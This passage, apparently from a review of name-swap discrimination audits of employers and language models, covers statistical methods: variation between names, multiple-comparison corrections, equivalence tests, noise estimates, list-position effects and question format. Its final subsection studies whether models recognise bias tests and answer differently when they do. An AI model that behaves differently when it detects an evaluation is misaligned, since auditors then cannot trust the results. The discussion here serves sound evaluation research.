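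Within each of the four groups, the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that all first names had the same chance of a contact (the smallest p-value was 0.24). The same was true of surnames within each race. These results alone are weak evidence that the names are equivalent. With about 1,100 applications per name, the standard error of each name's contact rate is roughly 1.3 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss differences of half a point.

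A later paper by the same economists, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), estimates the size of the differences directly. It subtracts the variance that chance would produce from the variance of the observed contact rates. The remaining standard deviation is 1.0 percentage point across all 76 names and 1.1 points across the four group averages. The group figure cannot be larger than the figure for all names, so both contain some error, but they suggest that race and gender account for nearly all the variation between names. When the researchers ranked the names by contact rate without using race, only 8 of the top 38 were distinctively Black.

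The racial gap is therefore unlikely to depend on the choice of names. Even if the true differences among names of the same race had a standard deviation of one point, using 38 names per race would add a standard error of only 0.23 points, small compared with the 2.1-point gap.

This supports the fourth premise for these employers, but it doesn't establish the second. The economists acknowledge that some other property that closely tracks race could still cause the gap. They consider class an unlikely candidate because it varies widely among names of the same race, so if class caused the gap, contact rates should vary among those names too. They also accept that employers may be acting partly on stereotypes about productivity, but expect courts to treat this as a pretext for illegal discrimination. A regression that adjusted for such stereotypes could therefore exclude from the estimated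 gap some of the conduct that the law prohibits.

Language models may behave differently from employers. Names within a group differ in frequency and tokenization, which can affect a model's answers, and a tester can collect enough answers to detect tiny differences between names. Testers should therefore estimate the variation between names for each model and task.

### Correcting for many comparisons

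An audit that covers several models, tasks and groups estimates many gaps, and some will look significant by chance. With 36 independent tests at the usual 5 percent level, an unbiased model would produce 1.8 false positives on average and at least one 84 percent of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. This limits the chance of even one false positive to 5 percent, but it makes real gaps hard to detect.

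The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/36, the second with 2 × 0.05/36, and so on. The largest p-value below its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones.

Suppose five tests have p-values of 0.004, 0.022, 0.028, 0.30 and 0.70, and thresholds of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the largest one below its threshold, so the first three results are significant, even though the second is slightly above its own. With a Bonferroni correction, only the first would be significant.

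Vohra and Ravikiran applied this procedure to 36 planned comparisons, and none remained statistically significant. In lending, for example, the models rated applications with Black names 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale (95 percent interval 0.016 to 0.074). The corresponding p-value, between 0.002 and 0.003, would be convincing for a single planned test.

Kline and colleagues used a related method to decide which companies discriminate against Black applicants. At a false discovery rate of 5 percent, they identified 23 of the 108 companies, and they would expect at least 22 of those 23 to have a real gap.

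None of these corrections can fix a standard error that ignores names. The 2-point gap that seemed to be 30 standard errors from zero would pass any of them. When a test does account for names, the corrections are very hard to pass with short name lists. A simple test shuffles the group labels among the names and checks how often the shuffled gap is as large as the real one. With five names per group, there are only 252 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. In a family of 36 comparisons, no result could then pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure unless at least six passed together.

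### Showing that a gap is small

A gap that is not statistically significant may be zero, or the test may be too weak to detect a real one. In the hiring part of *AgentFairBench*, a test with 24 sets of applications and two runs of each had a 98 percent chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) but only a 66 percent chance of detecting a medium one (0.5). Its developers conclude that a null result rules out large effects with reasonable confidence but provides little information about an effect of 0.4. Correcting for many comparisons makes null results even less informative about fairness, because it raises the evidence needed to declare a gap.

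An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as some margin, and requires evidence that it is smaller. The tester fixes the margin in advance, such as 2 points, and runs two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the gap is 2 points or more in favor of group A, and the second tests the hypothesis that it is 2 points or more in favor of group B. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5 percent level, the tester can conclude that the gap is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90 percent interval for the gap lies between −2 and 2.

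Suppose two tests both find a gap of 1 point. The first has a standard error of 0.3 and a 90 percent interval of 0.5 to 1.5, so the gap is statistically significant but smaller than the margin. The second has five names per group and a standard error of 1.9, which gives an interval of −2.5 to 4.5. It shows neither that there is a gap nor that the gap is small. Even if the second test had found a gap of zero, its interval would run from −3.5 to 3.5 and not fit within the margin.

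Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the disparities in an earlier study. For hiring ratings, the margin was 0.090 points and the 90 percent interval reached 0.084, so they could rule out a gap as large as the published one. For hiring rankings, the margin was 0.067 positions. They found no significant gap in their first sample, but could not rule out a gap as large as 0.174 positions. After they added 12,000 ranked applications, that limit fell to 0.052, below the margin. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so the lack of a significant result there does not show that the gap was below the margin.

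In Young and Matthews's audit, none of the 1,386 comparisons in the second study survived correction, and all differences in pain ratings were smaller than one point on a 0-to-10 scale. But for decisions about strong opioids, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between groups in the first study. They describe the opioid results as no detected difference, not as proof of no difference. They calculated their intervals by resampling the medical cases and used only two names per group. Where names were the only cue, even the result for pain ratings may therefore not extend to other names.

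Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Kline and colleagues found no significant difference in contact rates between men and women overall, but the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between companies because some favored men and others favored women. A test that averages over jobs or models can miss bias in the same way, and an equivalence test on that average would not reveal it.

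The margin should reflect how the scores affect people. In one of the significant hiring tests in *AgentFairBench*, the six groups' average scores were within 2.67 points of each other, which would satisfy a margin of 3 points if the estimates were exact. But the model advanced 64.6 percent of applications with Black women's names and 50.0 percent of those with white men's names. These rates are noisy because they come from only 24 applications, each scored twice per group. Still, a small difference in scores can matter a great deal when many applicants are close to the cutoff, so a tester concerned with who gets an interview should also set a margin for selection rates.

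## Noise, list position and question format in decision audits

Some researchers report that language models favor white applicants, others that they favor Black applicants, and some find almost no difference. Their audits used different models and names, and also asked the models different questions. The third premise of a name-swap test is that the measuring procedure does not itself create a gap. Several recent studies show how this premise can fail.

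### Hiring audits with different results

An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, had five models write more than two million e-mails telling applicants the outcome of their job applications, and let the models choose the outcome. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used three embedding models, which turn a whole document into a vector, to find the résumés most similar to a job description. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, created fictitious applicants for 6,007 real job postings and asked 14 models whether to invite each applicant to a phone screen. The table compares these audits with two from earlier sections.

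| Audit | Task | Names | Control for other properties of names | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Write an acceptance or rejection e-mail | 50 first names in each of six groups | Excluded very rare names | Hispanic men's names had the lowest acceptance rate in three of five models |
| *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* | Choose one applicant from a list, or suggest a salary | 40 first names in each of eight groups | None | Models chose white women's names most often, but often offered Black men's names higher salaries than white men's |
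| Wilson and Caliskan | Match résumés to job descriptions | 120 first names with one surname | Two ways of matching name frequency | White names had an advantage in 85.1% of tests, but the direction could change with the matching |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate real teaching applications from 1 to 5 | 20 full names in each of eight groups | None, but most models recognized the intended race and gender | Most models gave women and minority applicants moderately higher ratings |
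| Gao and colleagues | Answer yes or no to a phone screen | Distinctive full names from two field experiments | None | GPT-3.5 favored white names; nine of 13 later models favored Black names |

None of these audits could separate race from class, and only Wilson and Caliskan could examine the effect of name frequency. They compared the Black names with two lists of white names, one with names as frequent in a text corpus as the Black names and the other with frequencies that reflected the larger white share of the US population. Switching between the lists could change whether Black or white names did better in most comparisons.

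Even the exact matching has a weakness, because the lists include the names Kenya and Virginia, and a count of these words in ordinary text would presumably include mentions of the country and the state.

Four of the five audits tested GPT-3.5, with conflicting results. Gao and colleagues gave it 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the applicant's name. It accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points, and it favored men by 1.92 points. But when Gaebler and colleagues had it rate teaching applications, it gave women and minority applicants moderately higher scores. In the e-mails it wrote for An and colleagues, it accepted women more often than men in every racial group.

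The researchers may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, so this does not prove that the question caused the disagreement. But it does weaken Gao and colleagues' main conclusion that hiring bias reversed between generations of models. Their case for an earlier preference for white applicants rests on GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023 that they tested. Their evidence about later models is broader, since nine of them favored Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and seven of these gaps remained significant after correction for multiple tests. However, they clustered their standard errors by job posting rather than name, so the smallest gaps may depend on the names they used.

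### One model, different questions

Comparisons within a single audit are more informative because the model and the names stay the same. An and colleagues varied how the prompt described the applicant's qualifications. When the prompt left them out, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters accepted 34.8 percent of Black women and 30.6 percent of white men. When the prompt described the applicant as "somewhat qualified", the figures were 33.1 and 37.1 percent. Either prompt alone would have shown a gap of about four points, but the two gaps were in opposite directions.

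In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, which names GPT-3.5 favored depended on both the task and the amount of information. When it chose from lists of eight applicants, it picked Black men's names most often for only one of 40 occupations. But when it read a short biography and suggested a salary, it suggested higher salaries for Black men's names than for white men's in 16 of 28 occupations and lower salaries in only one. Without the biography, it suggested the highest salaries for white men's names in all nine occupations where the groups differed significantly.

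Asking a model to choose from a list can turn a tiny preference into a large gap. If a model scores two equally qualified applicants 70.1 and 70.0 and always chooses the higher score, the same applicant gets the job every time. The researchers recommend against asking a model to choose one of several candidates, because this may magnify preferential treatment.

Adding detail to a prompt can also undo an attempt to reduce bias. *AgentFairBench* cites a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, which found that telling models to avoid bias reduced hiring gaps in simple prompts but stopped working once the prompts contained realistic context. A good result on a short, artificial prompt is therefore weak evidence about a real hiring system.

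### Why six names differ more than two runs

*AgentFairBench* gives a model the same application under six names, one for each combination of three races and two genders. It measures disparity partly by the spread, the highest of the six scores minus the lowest, averaged over applications. Some spread is inevitable, because models often give different scores to identical prompts. The developers at first estimated this noise by comparing two runs of the same prompt. The spread over six names was about 2.4 times the difference between the two runs, which they interpreted as substantial disparity.

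They later realized that the comparison was unfair. The highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers, because each additional number can widen the range but never narrow it. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of σ and follow a normal distribution, the expected values are:

Difference between two runs = 1.128σ

Range over six runs = 2.534σ

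Ratio = 2.534 / 1.128 = 2.25

For example, if σ is 4 points, two runs differ by 4.5 points on average, and six runs have an average range of 10.1 points. A model that completely ignored names would therefore appear to have a spread 2.25 times its noise. The original ratio of 2.4 was only slightly higher, and the developers no longer treat it as evidence of disparity.

The same problem affects yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a model accepts an applicant 10 percent of the time, whatever the name. Two runs give different answers 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Six runs include both an acceptance and a rejection 47 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶), which is 2.6 times as often.

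The corrected method compares the spread over six names with the spread over six runs under one name, which the developers estimated from repeated calls. The original method put the spread above the noise in 32 of 40 tests, but the corrected method did so in only 10. The developers give little weight to those 10 because the models gave almost the same answer every time. The estimated noise was therefore close to zero, which can make the ratio of spread to noise very large even when the spread is small.

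### What remained after the correction

The spread does not show whether the same group tends to score lowest, because it would be equally large if the lowest-scoring group changed from one application to the next. The developers therefore added a permutation test. It shuffles each application's six scores among the groups and checks how often the gap between the highest and lowest group averages is at least as large as in the real data.

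The two tests can disagree. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread was 1.9 times the noise in one hiring audit and 2.4 times in one lending audit, but the groups had no consistent order in either. In other audits, the spread was no larger than the noise, but some groups scored lower consistently enough for the shuffling test to detect it.

The final dataset contains 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage by four models, three from Anthropic and one from Meta. After correction for 34 comparisons, four shuffling tests remained significant, all in hiring. The differences between groups were small, with a standard deviation 0.16 to 0.31 times the noise in a single answer. The original analysis plan, which counted some overlapping data twice, would have given six significant results, and a stricter correction would have given three.

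White men's names came last in all four tests, but the shuffling test shows only that the groups differ, not which one is unusual. Two further hiring tests of Anthropic's Haiku model narrowly missed significance. White men's names came last in one of them, but Black men's names came last in the other, which had the largest gap in the study, 4.54 points between the highest and lowest groups.

The developers had increased the number of hiring applications from 12 to 24 during the project, which allowed a partial replication. In the combined results, white men's names came last on both the old and the new applications. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from a few unusual applications, but it could still come from the particular names, because both sets used the same short lists.

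The developers also asked models to reason before deciding, to simulate a debate between two reviewers, or to say whether they wanted more information. None of these instructions consistently widened the spread.

### Comparing name changes with reruns

A poor estimate of noise can also make a model look less biased than it is. Young and Matthews dealt with this problem in their audit of pain management by using seeds, which are numbers that determine a model's random choices. Two similar prompts with the same seed tend to get the same answer. In one part of the audit, changing a patient's stated race or sex while keeping the same seed changed Gemma 3's decision about strong opioids 5.7 percent of the time. Rerunning an identical prompt with a new seed changed it 17.9 percent of the time.

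Only the reruns used new seeds, so comparing them with the identity changes can't show that identity matters less than noise. When the researchers changed both the identity and the seed, the decision changed 19.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than when they changed only the seed. In their second study, which covered many more models, changing the identity altered answers more often than a rerun did, by a median of 0.5 percentage points and a maximum of 4.2.

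Some prompts leave little room for bias to appear. In a pilot, Young and Matthews asked models to assess a patient's pain but included the patient's own pain rating in the case description. Two of the four models repeated that rating every time, so they could not have shown a difference between groups. The researchers removed the ratings before the main study. A similar problem remained for opioids, because nine of 17 model configurations offered one to the white male reference patient at least 95 percent of the time, which left little room to offer them more often to other patients.

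The choice of reference group can also create a pattern. Gemma 3 seemed to rate pain slightly higher for all seven other groups than for white men. Their ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than those for a patient called Greg Baker, but only 0.010 points higher than those for one called Todd Walsh. Baker's low score had made all seven groups look favored. None of these differences was significant after correction, but a tester who treated the seven results as separate pieces of evidence would have been misled, because they all depended on the same low score.

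### Rating and ranking the same applications

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of a question can reverse a gap between groups. Results from FairFund-Bench, an earlier benchmark by Martin Lukk, had suggested that it could. In that benchmark, models gave Black applicants 0.090 points more than white applicants when rating requests for charitable aid one at a time, but placed Asian applicants 0.067 positions lower when ranking requests side by side. The reversal was limited, because the ranking penalty did not extend to Black applicants.

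The new audit used 12 applications each for hiring, lending and triage, taken from *AgentFairBench*, and 40 full names, five for each combination of four races and two genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 40,726 requests. They rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked lists of four. The main test, which the researchers fixed in advance, was whether the gap between Black and white applicants in hiring would change direction between rating and ranking.

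It did not. The difference between the two gaps was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The 36 planned comparisons from the previous section covered three domains, three question formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female), and none was significant after correction.

The method may have been unable to detect a gap. To check, the researchers planted disparities of known size in some of the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The method can therefore detect large disparities, but this check does not show that it can detect one as small as the penalty in the charitable-aid study.

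The previous section's equivalence tests give stronger evidence, but they rule out a ranking penalty of that size only for hiring. The ratings also provide weak evidence of a small advantage for Black applicants. In hiring, the advantage was 0.047 points, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092, and it was positive in four of the five models. It would be significant in a single planned test, but not after correction for 36 tests.

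Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no results are harder to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues. Averaged over the five models, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the interval rules out a gap of more than about half a point in either direction. Gao and colleagues found seven larger gaps in favor of Black names, including one of 1.04 points for Qwen3.5, which both teams tested. The average can hide a gap in a single model, and the two teams used different applications and prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 hiring applications, so their results may not extend to other applicants.

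Vohra and Ravikiran also tried the original charitable-aid materials on their five models. Black applicants again received higher ratings and Asian applicants lower rankings, but neither result was statistically significant. Something about the materials may have produced the original pattern. Another possible explanation is that Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in their rankings, whereas the earlier audits made models rank applicants without ties. They acknowledge that forcing a strict order may have caused part of the reversal.

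The audit also has the usual limitations of name-based tests. The researchers could not separate race from class, and they did not check how well the models inferred race from the names. A weak signal of race could therefore partly explain the small gaps.

### List position and wording

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions on average, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. This average is larger than the 0.067-position penalty in the charitable-aid study.

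Position did not distort the comparison between groups here, because the researchers put each race in each position equally often. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* changed the order of the names in its lists for the same reason. Random order works well with many lists, but with only a few, one group may still come first more often by chance.

In the new audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, being listed first had an effect of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so there is no conclusive evidence for the title's suggestion that such effects matter more than demographic ones.

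As the first section explained, an apparent effect of wording in this audit came from weaker applications under the Black names, an imbalance caused by how the researchers had combined names with applications. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a program cycles through four applications and six names at the same time. It combines application 1 with name 1 in the first request, name 5 in the fifth and name 3 in the ninth. The pattern then repeats, so application 1 never appears with an even-numbered name. If all the odd-numbered names are Black and application 1 is weak, it lowers the average for Black names but not for white names.

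Something similar happened in the wording test. When the researchers reran it with an equal number of names from each group on each application, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for white names.

The mistake is easy to miss because the main experiment, which combined every application with every name, was sound. The wording test used only a sample of those combinations. A tester who uses a smaller sample to save money should check that each group still appears equally often on each application.

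### When models recognize the test

A model that receives four identical applications under names from four racial groups may detect a bias test and rank them equally, even if it would treat real applicants differently. To test for this, Vohra and Ravikiran used four kinds of lists. In a separate session, they showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for, first as a multiple-choice question and later as an open one.

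| Applications in the list | What else differed | Lists with all four tied | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Race suggested by the name | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical | A hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different in quality | Race suggested by the name | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different in quality (placebo) | Names from one race and gender | 0% | 74% | 5% |

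The models tied all the otherwise identical applications, whether they differed in race or in a hobby, so ties are not a special response to race. They could be the sensible answer, since the instructions allowed equal ranks for applications that deserved equal priority. But the models also described the hobby lists as fairness tests, so the experiment cannot show whether they tied the applications because they recognized a test or because the content was the same.

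Whether a model says it recognizes a test depends on how the question is asked. In the placebo lists, all four names suggested the same race and gender, so there was no demographic difference to notice. Even so, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" 74 percent of the time when it was one of the options, but described the lists that way in their own words only 5 percent of the time. Offering the option seems to have prompted the answer.

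When asked an open question, models identified only 2 percent of the lists that mixed strong and weak applications as fairness tests, which suggests that mixing disguises a test fairly well. The true recognition rate is probably higher, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and the researchers scored the answers by searching for keywords. Lists of identical applications produced only ties and could not reveal a preference, so all the ranking results for race and gender come from the mixed lists.
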